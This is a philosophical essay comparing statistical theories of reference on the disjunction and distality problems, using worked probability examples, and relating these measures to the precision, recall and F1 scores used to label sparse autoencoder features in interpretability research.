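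No theory in the table handles both disjunctions and distality. Roche and Sober call the task of handling both "the hard problem", and they show that joining a theory that handles one to a theory that handles the other does not solve it. There are 120 ways to choose two or more of the seven conditions, and each set can be joined with "and" or "or", so there are 240 combined theories, all of which fail.

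When "and" joins the conditions, a candidate must meet all of them. Four of the conditions exclude the horse in every chain of the specified type: the condition that *K* makes *t* certain, the highest world-to-head rate, and the two that compare increases. Any combination containing one of these therefore fails on distality. Any combination containing the highest head-to-world rate excludes *X* in favour of "*X* or *Y*". The only remaining combination requires that *t* make *K* certain and that each raise the other's probability. It fails because *t* sometimes occurs with *Y* and so cannot make *X* certain.

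Joining the conditions with "or" makes it hard to keep the wrong candidates out. The image always meets conditions that require an increase, the largest increase, or the highest world-to-head rate, and "*X* or *Y*" always has the highest head-to-world rate. Under the one remaining combination, *t* refers to *K* if either makes the other certain. A horse can qualify only if *t* makes it certain, and then the image qualifies too.

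Weakening the theories doesn't help either. If each condition is only necessary for reference, the results are the same as in the table, and if each is only sufficient, no theory can exclude any candidate.

### Correlation and average mutual information

Philosophers have often used "correlation" loosely for a high conditional probability. Fodor did so when he argued that a symbol always correlates better with a disjunction than with its parts. The standard statistical measure for two events is

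*r* = [P(*K* and *t*) − P(*K*)P(*t*)] / √[P(*K*)P(not *K*)P(*t*)P(not *t*)].

Fodor's claim is false on this measure. For our subject, *t* has a correlation of 0.74 with horses but only 0.43 with "horses or cows". But Roche and Sober prove that correlation always favours the nearest cause in a chain that meets their assumptions.

Average mutual information has the same fault, because of a standard theorem called the data-processing inequality. If a horse affects *t* only through the image, then *t* cannot carry more information about whether a horse is there than about whether the image is there. A photocopy of a photograph similarly cannot show more of the original scene than the photograph did. The figures for the imaginary subject are:

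| Link in the chain | Correlation with *t* | Average mutual information with *t* (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Open gate | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| Horse | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Horse-like image | 0.95 | 0.45 |

Average mutual information is defined for a whole variable, so it doesn't by itself select one of its values as the referent. Roche and Sober therefore test a two-stage theory, in which the average selects the variable that shares the most information with *t* and the pointwise score then selects one of that variable's values. The theory fails at the first stage, because "horse or no horse" never has a higher average than "image or no image".

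The philosopher Nicholas Shea avoids mutual information in his theory of content partly for this reason. Heemskerk reports Shea's concern that an organism may share more mutual information with proximal properties than with the things that explain why its behaviour succeeds. The inequality makes this possibility a rule for any simple chain. It doesn't extend to every measure, and Roche and Sober found an unusual one that passes both of their tests.

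### Several views of the same horse

A referee suggested to Roche and Sober that *t* might still refer to a distal cause, such as a horse, because a horse can cause different retinal states on different occasions. If each of those states always causes *t*, a horse may be more probable given *t* than any particular retinal state is.

We can test this by replacing the single horse-like image with side, front and rear views. Suppose that each encounter produces at most one view, and each view always causes *t*. Horses produce 40 of the 50 side views, 30 of the 40 front views and 10 of the 20 rear views, while cows produce the rest. The other 20 horses produce none of these views.

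| Candidate | Encounters | Occasions on which *t* occurs | World-to-head rate | Head-to-world rate | Average mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side view | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Front view | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Rear view | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Any of the three views | 110 | 110 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Horses | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

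The suggestion doesn't help with Rupert's measure or Usher's item condition, because each view has a perfect world-to-head rate and the rate for horses can't be as high. Since the three views tie, *t* has no referent under Usher's strict comparison. Under Rupert's tie rule, *t* would refer to all three views if they were natural kinds.

Horses have a higher head-to-world rate than any single view. They also share more average mutual information with *t* than the side view does, 0.24 bits against 0.18. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which would rule it out only if the side view screened off the horse from *t*. It doesn't, because a horse can also cause *t* through the front and rear views. In the 950 encounters without a side view, *t* occurs on 40 of the 60 occasions when a horse is present and on only 20 of the 890 when no horse is.

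"Any of the three views" does screen off the horse, because *t* occurs exactly when one of them is present, whatever animal is there. The inequality therefore applies to the three views taken together, and their average of 0.50 bits is more than twice the figure for horses. Their head-to-world rate is also higher, at 1.00. Roche and Sober similarly reply to the referee that even if a horse is more probable than each retinal state given *t*, it may be no more probable than the disjunction of those states.

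Usher doesn't exclude disjunctions, so his theory allows "any of the three views", even though a defender could object that it is as artificial as "horses, or cows at dusk". A brain can also turn this disjunction into a single state. If a group of neurons fires in response to each of the three views, and *t* depends on the views only through that group, then the group's firing is an ordinary link in the chain. It screens off the horse, and we can describe it without a disjunction.

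The same applies when a horse can cause *t* through more than one sense. If the subject can hear a horse behind a barn, no retinal image screens off the horse, so the theorem doesn't apply to retinal images. It does apply to any later brain state that combines the signals from the eyes and ears before causing *t*. If the signals first meet at *t*, only a combination of earlier visual and auditory states can screen off the horse.

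## Attempts to restore distal reference

The proof about the nearest cause applies only if the retinal image is a candidate referent alongside the horse, and only to certain measures. One can therefore avoid its conclusion by excluding the image or changing the measure. Rupert and Eliasmith exclude some candidates, while Roche and Sober found a measure that sometimes favours the horse. Artiga and Sebastián suggest adding the representation's function, which isn't statistical.

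### Excluding everything that isn't a natural kind

Under BT1 only natural kinds compete, and neither a horse-like image nor an open gate seems to be a natural kind. If we exclude both, only horses remain in the imaginary subject's causal chain, so the symbol *t* refers to horses even though the image has a higher success rate.

Artiga and Sebastián reply with a dilemma. If photons, or certain neural states in early vision, are natural kinds, they remain candidates for reference and the problem is as bad as before. If they aren't natural kinds, the theory implies that no symbol refers to them, although some mental states do represent such things. Artiga and Sebastián expect Rupert to face the problem of unwanted candidates, because he treats any kind that is interesting and useful to a successful non-intentional science as a natural kind.

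Photons are a poor example of a candidate that could displace horses as the referent of *t*. They are certainly a natural kind, but they help cause nearly every symbol that a person tokens by sight. If all of the subject's 1,000 encounters were visual, photons contributed to all of them, so their success rate for *t* is only 0.11, the same as the heart's. The candidates that could displace horses are more specific patterns, such as the firing of a particular group of neurons.

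Rupert would find it hard to keep all such patterns off his list. He names neurophysiology among the sciences whose laws could show that a class is a natural kind. Suppose *t* is the firing of neurons in group B, and group A makes them fire. If neurophysiologists have useful generalisations about group A's firing, that firing is a natural kind. If it also screens off the horse, it has a higher success rate than horses do. Rupert could answer that a purely physical description of group A isn't enough to make its firing a natural kind, just as such a description isn't enough for the class of objects that have shattered windscreens. This answer may exclude a group of neurons that differs from one brain to the next, but it wouldn't exclude a cell like the blowfly's H1, which researchers can find in fly after fly and do generalise about.

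Excluding neural patterns may be a smaller problem than the dilemma suggests. A neuroscientist can think about retinal images, but BT1 doesn't cover symbols whose reference depends on intentions. Rupert also suggests that the first states the senses produce may have no extensions. If so, no early visual state refers to a pattern of light, and a theory is right to exclude such patterns as referents of those states.

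However, this suggestion concerns which states refer, and the distality problem concerns what they refer to. A state that refers to nothing can still be in another state's extension, just as a horse refers to nothing but is in the extension of the symbol for horses. The suggestion therefore makes it less objectionable to exclude early sensory states as referents, but it isn't a reason to exclude them.

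A problem remains in any case. An infant might have a basic symbol for a state of its own body, such as low blood sugar. Rupert can admit low blood sugar as a referent because physiologists find it a useful kind. But they find neural firing useful too, so he needs some other reason to exclude it.

Rupert's 2018 work on mental representation doesn't supply that reason. A state can meet his conditions by affecting behaviour towards whatever the theory of content assigns to it. If the theory assigned retinal images to *t*, the subject's behaviour towards horses would not help *t* to meet them. At most, it would follow that *t* is not a mental representation, not that it refers to horses.

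The restriction also changes what the statistics contribute. Roche and Sober call a causal theory purely probabilistic if it uses only a set of candidate causes and the probabilities that connect them with the representation. BT1 fits this description once someone has supplied the list of natural kinds. The success rates then select horses over cows, but the image is excluded only because it isn't on the list.

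### Excluding what the nervous system computes

Eliasmith saw in 2000 that his own theory had a distality problem. A neural state probably depends most strongly on another neural state that acts on it, so neural states would mostly refer to one another. He therefore requires a referent to meet three conditions:

- It has the highest statistical dependence with the representation.
- Energy passes from it to the representation, or from the representation to it.
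- No computation inside the nervous system accounts for the dependence.

The energy condition rules out reference between the brain states of two people looking at the same cat. One person's brain state may depend more strongly on the other's than on the cat, but no energy passes between the two brain states.

Eliasmith explains the computational condition with the example of reaching for a pen. The brain sends a copy of its command to an emulator, a circuit that predicts the feedback the arm will send about its position. The prediction arrives before the feedback, so the brain can slow the arm in time. The emulator's state depends most strongly on this feedback, which is another neural state. But a computation connects the emulator with the feedback, so the condition excludes the feedback and the emulator refers to the position of the arm. We can't exclude the feedback just because it comes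 later, since Eliasmith wants to allow referents that a representation helps to cause. For example, one neural state refers to the horizontal position of the eye because it makes the eye move there.

The condition allows some internal referents. Suppose you watch a live scan of your own brain and think about one of the neural states shown on the screen. Your thought depends on that state through the scanner, and no computation in your brain explains the dependence, so the thought can refer to the state.

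Artiga and Sebastián object that the condition is circular. Many researchers define computations as operations on representations. On that view, we can't tell whether two brain states are computationally related until we know whether they are representations and how their contents are related, which is what the theory is supposed to determine. Eliasmith comes close to conceding this when he says that we can use physical theory to identify a neuron as an object but need a theory of content to identify it as a representation.

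He could avoid the circularity by defining a computation as any regular way in which some neurons' firing determines the firing of others. Almost every neural cause of *t* would then be part of a computation, so the condition would in effect rule out neural referents, except where the connection runs outside the nervous system.

Artiga and Sebastián also argue that the condition excludes both too little and too much. It excludes too little because some of the unwanted candidates are not neural states. Suppose the horse-like image is the pattern of light that falls on the retina before any cell responds. This pattern is an external cause, and no computation in the nervous system connects it with *t* until the cells respond. It still screens off the horse, and it shares more average mutual information with *t* than horses do. The condition therefore moves the referent only as far as the light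 on the retina. Roche and Sober distinguish the distality problem from a "solipsism problem", which a theory solves if it lets thoughts refer to something outside the mind, and Eliasmith has an answer only to the solipsism problem.

The condition excludes too much because some brain states seem to represent other states of the brain or body. The emulator may be an example. Eliasmith describes its function as predicting feedback from the arm, but the condition implies that it doesn't refer to that feedback.

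### Squaring the probabilities

Roche and Sober looked for a purely probabilistic way out. One measure that fails, the increase P(*K*|*t*) − P(*K*), always favours the nearest cause in the kind of chain they consider. They tried squaring both probabilities:

score of *K* = P(*K*|*t*)² − P(*K*)²

On this measure, the middle cause can score highest. In the distribution where it also had the highest head-to-world rate, it scores 0.393, compared with 0.377 for the nearest cause and 0.277 for the farthest. The measure can also give the right answer on the disjunction problem. In one of Roche and Sober's distributions, *X* scores 0.123, while *Y* and "*X* or *Y*" both have negative scores. The measure therefore solves what they call the hard problem, which none of the seven simple theories or their 240 combinations could solve.

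We can see how it works by factoring the difference of squares:

P(*K*|*t*)² − P(*K*)² = [P(*K*|*t*) − P(*K*)] × [P(*K*|*t*) + P(*K*)]

The first bracket is the ordinary increase, and the second is larger for candidates that are probable to begin with. In the distribution above, the nearest cause has the larger increase, 0.48 against 0.42. But the middle cause is more common, so its second bracket is larger, 0.93 against 0.78, which is just enough to reverse the order. Squaring therefore restores some of the bias towards common candidates that makes the head-to-world rate favour disjunctions.

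This preference is a serious drawback. Roche and Sober strengthen the disjunction problem by requiring that *X* and *Y* each make *t* more likely, as things that cause *t* normally would. If *X* and *Y* exclude each other, the score of the disjunction is

score(*X* or *Y*) = score(*X*) + score(*Y*) + 2[P(*X*|*t*)P(*Y*|*t*) − P(*X*)P(*Y*)]

When both causes make *t* more likely, *t* also makes both causes more likely, so all three terms are positive. "*X* or *Y*" then always scores higher than *X* alone, and the subject's mistakes again count as correct.

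The measure fails even for the imaginary subject, although *t* makes a cow slightly less likely. Horses score 0.52, "horses or cows" scores 0.84 and the horse-like image scores 0.99. The measure therefore gives the wrong answer on both problems, although it gives the right one for some other distributions.

Roche and Sober don't recommend the theory. They call the measure "rather strange-looking" and ask why anyone should square the probabilities instead of raising them to the third or fourth power. Cubing them gives the same winners on the two distributions that favour the squared measure, so the tests provide no reason to prefer squares. Roche and Sober are encouraged, though, that a purely probabilistic theory can pass both tests. They compare the search for a better theory to research on natural selection, which biologists were right not to abandon when one of its explanations failed.

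### Reducing surprise

Weissglass (2020), in *Greatest surprise reduction semantics*, proposes that a signal's content is the event whose surprisal it reduces the most. Surprisal measures how unexpected an event is, and equals −log₂ P(*K*). An event that is certain has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of its probability adds one bit. The reduction is

−log₂ P(*K*) − [−log₂ P(*K*|*t*)] = log₂ [P(*K*|*t*) / P(*K*)]

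Weissglass offers this as a solution to the problems of misrepresentation and disjunction. For the imaginary subject, it does favour horses over "horses or cows":

| Candidate | Surprisal before *t* (bits) | Surprisal given *t* (bits) | Reduction (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse-like image | 3.05 | 0.00 | 3.05 |
| Horses | 3.32 | 0.46 | 2.86 |
| Horses or cows | 1.32 | 0.00 | 1.32 |

This is the formula for pointwise mutual information. The theory therefore ranks candidates as Usher's item condition does, and the proof about the nearest cause applies to it unchanged.

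The language of surprise gives another way to understand why the image wins. The subject occasionally meets a horse that produces no image, so even without the image there is a small chance, about 1.4 percent, that a horse is present. For any signal *s* that depends on the horse only through the image,

P(horse|*s*) = 0.014 + 0.714 × P(image|*s*)

The symbol *t* raises the probability of the image from 0.121 to 1, a factor of 8.3. It raises the probability of a horse from 0.10 to 0.73, a factor of only 7.3, because both horse probabilities include the constant 0.014, which makes the proportional increase smaller. This holds for any starting probability that averages over such signals, whether or not the average gives common signals more weight. If every horse produced the image, the constant would be zero and the two factors would be equal.

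Weissglass acknowledges a further difficulty, the partition problem. The theory compares events but doesn't determine how to divide the world into them. If the division includes horses but not retinal images, *t* refers to horses. The distality problem then becomes the problem of justifying that division. Weissglass's formula can't justify it, just as Rupert's success rates can't justify his list of kinds.

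### Adding functions

Artiga and Sebastián think the most promising approach is to appeal to a mechanism's function, meaning what evolution or learning selected it to do. A brain state might correlate best with a nearby pattern and still have the function of representing something farther away.

A function doesn't automatically pick out the distal object. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* illustrates this with a group of cells in a toad's midbrain that fires when a worm is in view. On the philosopher Karen Neander's theory, the firing represents worms because a mechanism in the toad has the function of producing it in response to worms. But the mechanism responds to worms by responding to worm-shaped patterns on the retina, and it has the function of responding to those too.

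Neander answers that the retinal pattern carries information about the worm, but the worm carries none about the pattern. When one candidate carries information about another but not vice versa, the representation is about the second. This asymmetry must come from the order of causes, because mutual information is symmetric. In the imaginary subject's chain, a horse is present 73 percent of the time when the image is, and the image is present 88 percent of the time when a horse is, so each is good evidence of the other.

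The philosopher Peter Schulte objects that Neander's rule can move the content too far from the representation. Imagine insects that turn red after eating potassium, and toads that evolved to catch red insects because toads need potassium. The red colour carries information about potassium, so the rule implies that the toad's visual state represents a potassium-rich snack. But Neander herself thinks such states represent only visible properties.

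Schulte's alternative, as Garson describes it, relies on constancy mechanisms, which produce the same representation from very different sensory inputs. For example, a tennis ball seems to stay the same size while its image on the retina grows. No single retinal pattern is therefore the normal cause of the representation, but a long disjunction of patterns could be. Schulte excludes the disjunction by requiring the content to be the most natural, or least disjunctive, normal cause. If several candidates remain, the content is the nearest one, which in the toad's case is the red speck.

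Garson considers the naturalness requirement ad hoc. The requirement resembles Rupert's restriction to natural kinds and has a similar weakness. If one group of neurons fires in response to any of the retinal patterns, that firing is a single, non-disjunctive cause nearer than the ball.

Garson prefers an answer that Dretske gave in 1986. Dretske thought that an organism with only one way to detect something, such as a bacterium that finds north with an internal magnet, has no clearly distal content. But suppose a kangaroo rat can recognise rattlesnakes by sight or sound, and can also learn new signs of them, such as a smell. The set of stimuli that trigger its snake representation can then keep growing. According to Garson, the mechanism shared by the species has the function of responding to whichever stimuli the animal learns to associate with snakes, rather than to any particular list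 of stimuli, and the only content that stays the same throughout is the snake.

Learning doesn't produce this result on the statistical theories. Suppose the rat can see 60 percent of the snakes it encounters and hear half of them, independently, and that either sign always triggers the representation. The world-to-head rate for snakes is then 0.80. If the rat also learns a smell that half the snakes give off, again independently, the rate rises to 0.90. Each sign still has a higher rate, 1.00, so the representation never comes to refer to snakes.

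Dretske's answer works well against lists of stimuli, but perhaps not against later brain states. If sight, sound and smell all act through one group of neurons just before the representation, that group can stay the same while the rat learns new signs, so its firing is also a constant cause. To exclude this firing, Dretske would need to appeal to something else, such as that the rat's escape succeeds because the rat gets away from a snake. The content would then depend on what the behaviour achieves.

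Artiga and Sebastián doubt that information plays an important role in such a theory. If states depend most strongly on near things but represent distant ones, it isn't obvious how the strength of the dependence could explain what they represent.

A defender of the statistical theories could use function to determine which candidates compete and statistics to choose among them. Heemskerk's maxMI does this by limiting the candidates to items that could help explain what the system does. Rupert could develop a similar view from his suggestion that natural-kind symbols may have evolved to refer to homogeneous kinds. He attributes this function only to the class of such symbols, not to individual ones. We could extend his suggestion by saying that the class has the function of referring to kinds of things in the surroundings. This would rule out retinal images and neural states, and the success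 rates would then select horses over cows.

This combination is no longer purely statistical, and the case of the bees and droneflies shows its limits. Both are kinds of things in the predator's surroundings, so a function that belongs to the whole class of symbols leaves both as possible referents. If droneflies trigger the predator's state more reliably, the combined account still implies that the state refers to droneflies. A more specific function, such as helping the predator avoid stings, would favour bees, but without any comparison of rates. The rates could still be evidence about the function, since a state that never responded to bees would be unlikely to have evolved to detect them.

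## What precision and recall measure when features are labelled

Researchers who interpret neural networks seldom ask what a feature refers to. They want a short description that fits its activity, and they choose one by comparing rates similar to those in Rupert's and Usher's theories. Here the event *t* is the firing of a feature, and *K* is the property that a description names, such as the presence of a certain word in a text.

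### How a feature gets its label

To label a feature, researchers collect texts that make it fire, ask one language model to describe them, and have another use the description to predict where the feature fires in new texts. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) traces this procedure to 2023 work on neurons by Steven Bills and colleagues, and notes that it is now standard for sparse autoencoders too.

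The texts used to label a feature are often the ones that activate it most strongly. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes a version that needs no second model. It labels each feature with the five distinct pieces of text, usually words or parts of words, on which the feature activated most strongly in a large collection of mathematical writing. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a refinement that deletes words from each text as long as the feature keeps at least half of its original activation. The remaining words show more clearly what it takes to activate the feature.

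The tests in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* guard against several easy ways for a description to succeed. The describing model saw up to ten of a feature's strongest examples and five from each quarter of its range, so weak activations counted too. The test passages came from separate articles and included up to 50 that activated the feature and 50 random ones that did not. A harder version used passages in which the feature was inactive but a similar one fired. Two language models each wrote descriptions and tested the other's.

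### Two meanings of "precision"

Precision has so far meant P(*K*|*t*), which treats the feature as a detector of *K*. But we can also treat the description as a prediction of when the feature will fire. A false alarm is then a case where *K* is present but the feature does not fire, so P(*t*|*K*) becomes precision and P(*K*|*t*) becomes recall.

| What predicts what | Head-to-world rate, P(*K* given *t*) | World-to-head rate, P(*t* given *K*) |
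|---|---|---|
| The feature predicts the property | Precision | Recall |
| The description predicts the feature | Recall | Precision |

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the second convention, so its "precision" is P(*t*|*K*), the quantity closest to Rupert's success rate. Oikarinen and colleagues note that the choice is arbitrary and has led to conflicting definitions. For example, a 2015 study showed people the images that most strongly activated a neuron and asked whether a label fitted them. That study called the proportion of fitting images precision, while Oikarinen and colleagues call it recall, so the formulas are less ambiguous than the names.

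### The "don't stop" feature

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) contains an example that shows why both rates matter. A feature fired at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" did well on the scoring method introduced by Bills and colleagues, although the feature does not fire on most uses of the word. Gao and colleagues say such labels have "good recall but poor precision". They use the second convention, so they mean that P(*K*|*t*) is high and P(*t*|*K*) is low. They add that the problem gets worse as autoencoders grow and their features become more specific.

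Suppose a text of 100,000 words contains "stop" 500 times, including 50 times in "don't stop" and 20 times in "can't stop". The feature fires on 48 of the uses in "don't stop", 18 of those in "can't stop" and nothing else.

| Label | Times it applies | Times the feature fires there | World-to-head rate | Head-to-world rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "don't stop" | 50 | 48 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| "don't stop" or "can't stop" | 70 | 66 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
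| "stop" | 500 | 66 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| any word | 100,000 | 66 | 0.0007 | 1.00 |

If we chose the label with the highest success rate, we would choose "don't stop" over "stop", just as we chose tigers over mammals. We would also choose "don't stop" over the label that covers both phrases, and that choice seems slightly too narrow. Rupert's rule for roughly equal rates would include both phrases, if phrases counted as natural kinds.

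Gao and colleagues also found labels with the opposite fault. Estimating P(*t*|*K*) for English descriptions was too expensive, because GPT-4 would have had to judge a great deal of text, so they built labels from short word patterns instead. In one example, P(*t*|*K*) was 0.97 but P(*K*|*t*) was only 0.56. The feature nearly always fired where the pattern occurred, but almost half of its firings were in places where the pattern was absent.

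### Why top activations favour broad labels

Checking a label only against texts that activate the feature measures P(*K*|*t*) alone. Fodor's argument about disjunctions then applies. "Stop" can't score lower than "don't stop", "any word" can't score lower than "stop", and a list of unrelated uses scores at least as high as any item on it. The method remains popular partly because it takes little work. As Oikarinen and colleagues explain, raters need to look only at the few inputs that activate the neuron strongly.

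People and language models rarely propose "any word" as a label, and researchers can add rules against such labels. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instructs judges to reject features that mix unrelated meanings and to be wary of broad lists and vague terms such as "things". Much like Rupert's natural-kinds-only assumption, these rules exclude candidates that would otherwise score well.

Researchers can also test P(*t*|*K*) directly by having a model write new texts that fit the label and checking whether the feature fires. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of labels that failed this test. One feature was labelled "web development instructions" on Neuronpedia, a public collection of features, but texts written to fit the label never activated it. The feature responded to material about one programming language, Dart. Another had a label about third-person singular verbs, but it fired on the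 word "Hates" in film titles.

Used alone, such a test has the opposite bias. A label that named only one film with "Hates" in its title might pass as easily as the correct label, because P(*t*|*K*) doesn't fall when a label leaves out some of the feature's activity.

### Two checks on scoring methods

Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 scores that researchers have used or could use to evaluate labels. They found that almost all existing methods can be written as a function of two lists, one of how strongly a neuron fires on each input and the other of whether the label applies to that input. Different teams had used different functions, often without giving a reason. Human ratings of top images measure P(*K*|*t*), some tests with generated images measure P(*t*|*K*), and Bills and colleagues measured the correlation between a neuron's real activations and those a language model predicted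 from the label.

Their motivating example has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the dogs and the cat, so its correct label is "pet". P(*K*|*t*) is 1 for both "pet" and "animal", and P(*t*|*K*) is 1 for "pet", "dog" and "cat", so only "pet" has a value of 1 for both.

They turned this example into two checks. In the missing labels test, they take a correct label and remove it from a random half of the inputs it applies to, which makes it too narrow. In the extra labels test, they add it to random inputs until it applies to twice as many, which makes it too broad. A good score should fall in both cases. The first two columns below give the percentage of neurons for which each score fell by more than 0.001, averaged over several vision and language settings. A score passes if the percentage is above 90 in both tests, and in simulations of ideal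 neurons as well.

| Score | Missing labels (%) | Extra labels (%) | Ranking of known neurons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-world rate | 98.7 | 0.0 | 0.67 | Fails |
| World-to-head rate | 45.7 | 99.8 | 0.80 | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 | 0.72 | Fails |
| AUC | 95.0 | 59.2 | 0.77 | Fails |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8 | 60.3 | 0.66 | Fails |
| Weighted pointwise mutual information | 95.9 | 58.8 | 0.80 | Borderline |
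| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 | 0.81 | Passes |
| Intersection over union | 93.6 | 99.8 | 0.81 | Passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6 | 99.5 | 0.84 | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 99.3 | 0.87 | Passes |
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 | 0.88 | Passes |

AUC is the probability that the label fits a random input that activates the neuron better than it fits a random input that doesn't. AUPRC combines precision and recall over every cut-off for saying that the label applies. The fourth column comes from a separate experiment on neurons with a known function, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier. It shows how well each score ranks correct pairs of neuron and label above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden neurons may behave differently, so the two checks are the more general evidence, although passing them is only a minimum requirement.

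The world-to-head rate fails the missing labels test for a reason that also applies to Rupert's theory. A random half of the horses causes *t* about as reliably as all the horses do, so the success rate is about the same for both classes. Rupert needs his restriction to natural kinds to exclude the random half. Usher's pointwise score has the same weakness, because halving *K* at random halves both P(*K*|*t*) and P(*K*), and their ratio stays the same.

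Most of the other failures come from rare features. In the invented text, the label "stop" gives the right prediction for 99.6 percent of the words, because nearly all of them are other words on which the feature does not fire. Accuracy therefore barely distinguishes "stop" from the correct label. In the simulations, every score except P(*K*|*t*) passed the extra labels test for neurons that fired on more than a tenth of the inputs.

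Sampling can hide the same fault. Correlation passes both checks on a representative sample but fails when half of the test inputs are strong activations and half are random. Suppose we test the label "stop" on 50 words that activate the feature and 50 random words that don't. The random words would include an average of only about 0.2 instances of "stop", so P(*t*|*K*) would be about 0.996 in the sample, although it is 0.13 in the whole text. The harder negatives in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* help because, if a similar feature fires on other uses of "stop", they include examples that the broad label gets wrong.

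### What a combined score adds

The scores that pass all use both rates. F1 is their harmonic mean, and intersection over union divides the occasions when *K* and *t* occur together by the occasions when at least one of them occurs:

F1 = 2 × P(*K*|*t*) × P(*t*|*K*) / [P(*K*|*t*) + P(*t*|*K*)]

intersection over union = P(*K* and *t*) / P(*K* or *t*)

Oikarinen and colleagues prove that these two always rank labels in the same order. When both lists contain only yes-or-no values, cosine similarity is the square root of P(*K*|*t*) × P(*t*|*K*), and correlation is very close to this for rare features. All of these scores can be high only when both rates are high. Swapping the two rates doesn't change the scores, so the naming conflict can't affect them.

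In the invented text, F1 is 0.23 for "stop", 0.83 for "don't stop" and 0.97 for the label that covers both phrases, which seems the right order. The scores are less satisfactory for the imaginary subject who sometimes mistakes cows for horses. F1 is 0.76 for "horses" and 0.43 for "horses or cows", but 0.92 for "horses, or cows at dusk". A label gets a perfect score only if it applies exactly when *t* occurs. A researcher who wants to know what a feature fires on has reason to prefer such a label. But a theory on which *t* refers to whatever has the highest F1 would treat the subject's mistakes as correct. It would also favour the horse-like image, which scores 0.95.

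### Labels from mutual information

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders*, choose labels by a criterion that resembles Usher's. They argue that labels from top activations have a frequency bias. A text has one topic but contains many phrases and other linguistic patterns, so the strongest examples of a feature tend to repeat the same phrase even if the feature also encodes a topic. Their method instead draws the label from a fixed vocabulary. If *C* is the information that the feature encodes, the label is the set of *M* words that maximises

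mutual information of words and *C* = H(*C*) − H(*C*|words),

where H is entropy, or average surprisal. H(*C*) is the same for every set of words, so the best set is the one that leaves the least uncertainty about *C*. Usher's comparison of items simplifies in a similar way, because P(*t*) is the same for every item.

The two criteria still reward different things, because Usher's score is pointwise and Wu and colleagues use an average. On their criterion, a label scores lower if it misses part of what the feature encodes, and the highest-scoring label may be a varied list, like the disjunction "horses, or cows at dusk", which had the highest average score for the imaginary subject. Wu and colleagues want this variety. They report that their labels describe topics with more diverse words than other methods' labels, and that the labels helped them steer models to resist prompts designed to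 bypass the models' safeguards.

The weighted pointwise mutual information that Oikarinen and colleagues tested is closer to Usher's formula. It adds up log P(*K*|input) − λ log P(*K*) over the inputs that activate the neuron. The weight λ controls the penalty for common properties, and Usher's score corresponds to λ = 1. If λ is small, common properties keep most of their advantage and the score fails the extra labels test. Even when λ = 1, the two scores differ because the weighted version takes the logarithm for each input separately. One active input where *K* is clearly absent can lower the total a lot, so randomly removing labels reduces this score but not Usher's.

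*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the logarithm of Usher's ratio, P(*i*|*j*)/P(*i*), to pairs of features. It uses a normalised version to find features that have dissimilar labels but often occur in the same documents. Such pairs can reveal a bias in a collection of texts. Nobody would conclude that one of these features refers to the other. Usher would presumably agree, since he also requires that the referent can cause the representation.

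### Sensitivity without a written label

A low P(*t*|*K*) can mean that the label is too broad or that the feature is unreliable. Tian and colleagues try to separate these possibilities by leaving out the label. They show a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, ask it for 10 similar texts, and define the feature's sensitivity as the proportion of the new texts that activate it. Sensitivity is a world-to-head rate in which *K* means "texts like these".

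They applied the method to 2,061 of the roughly one million features in an autoencoder. Of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. So a feature can have a clear label and still fail to activate on most of the texts that seem to fit it. These failures don't occur because the generated texts are poor imitations of the feature's real examples. Human judges, who didn't know which texts were which, rated 79 percent of the generated texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of texts that did activate it.

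The judges couldn't see a difference, but the network might still respond to one. If so, the feature could reliably detect something narrower than "texts like these". In the same way, the "don't stop" feature would seem unreliable to anyone who thought it detected "stop". The study also excluded many features that were rare or needed a long context, so its results may not hold for them.

Low sensitivity doesn't by itself prevent reference on either theory, but a feature that fired on only 20 percent of texts about watermelons would be a poor tool for finding them all.

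### Finding the best feature for a concept

Researchers also start with a concept, such as harmful text, and look for the feature that detects it best. Usher's symbol condition involves the same kind of comparison, since it requires P(*K*|*t*) to be higher for *t* than for any other symbol.

Gao and colleagues took 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying the sentiment of a text. For each task they fitted a simple classifier to every feature separately and kept the feature whose classifier had the smallest error. The error, measured as cross-entropy, estimates how uncertain the answer remains once we know the feature's activation. The best feature is therefore roughly the one that shares the most average mutual information with the concept. Unlike Usher's condition, this comparison also penalises a feature for not activating when the concept is present.

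The difference matters when one feature absorbs another. Tian and colleagues illustrate absorption with a general feature for mathematics and a specific one for algebra. Training an autoencoder favours using few features at a time, so the general feature may not fire on algebra because the specific one already does. Suppose 100 passages are about mathematics, including 30 about algebra. The mathematics feature fires on none of the algebra passages, 66 of the other 70 and one passage about physics. The algebra feature fires on 29 of the algebra passages and nothing else.

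| Feature | Chance of mathematics, given the feature | Chance of the feature, given mathematics | F1 for mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics feature | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Algebra feature | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

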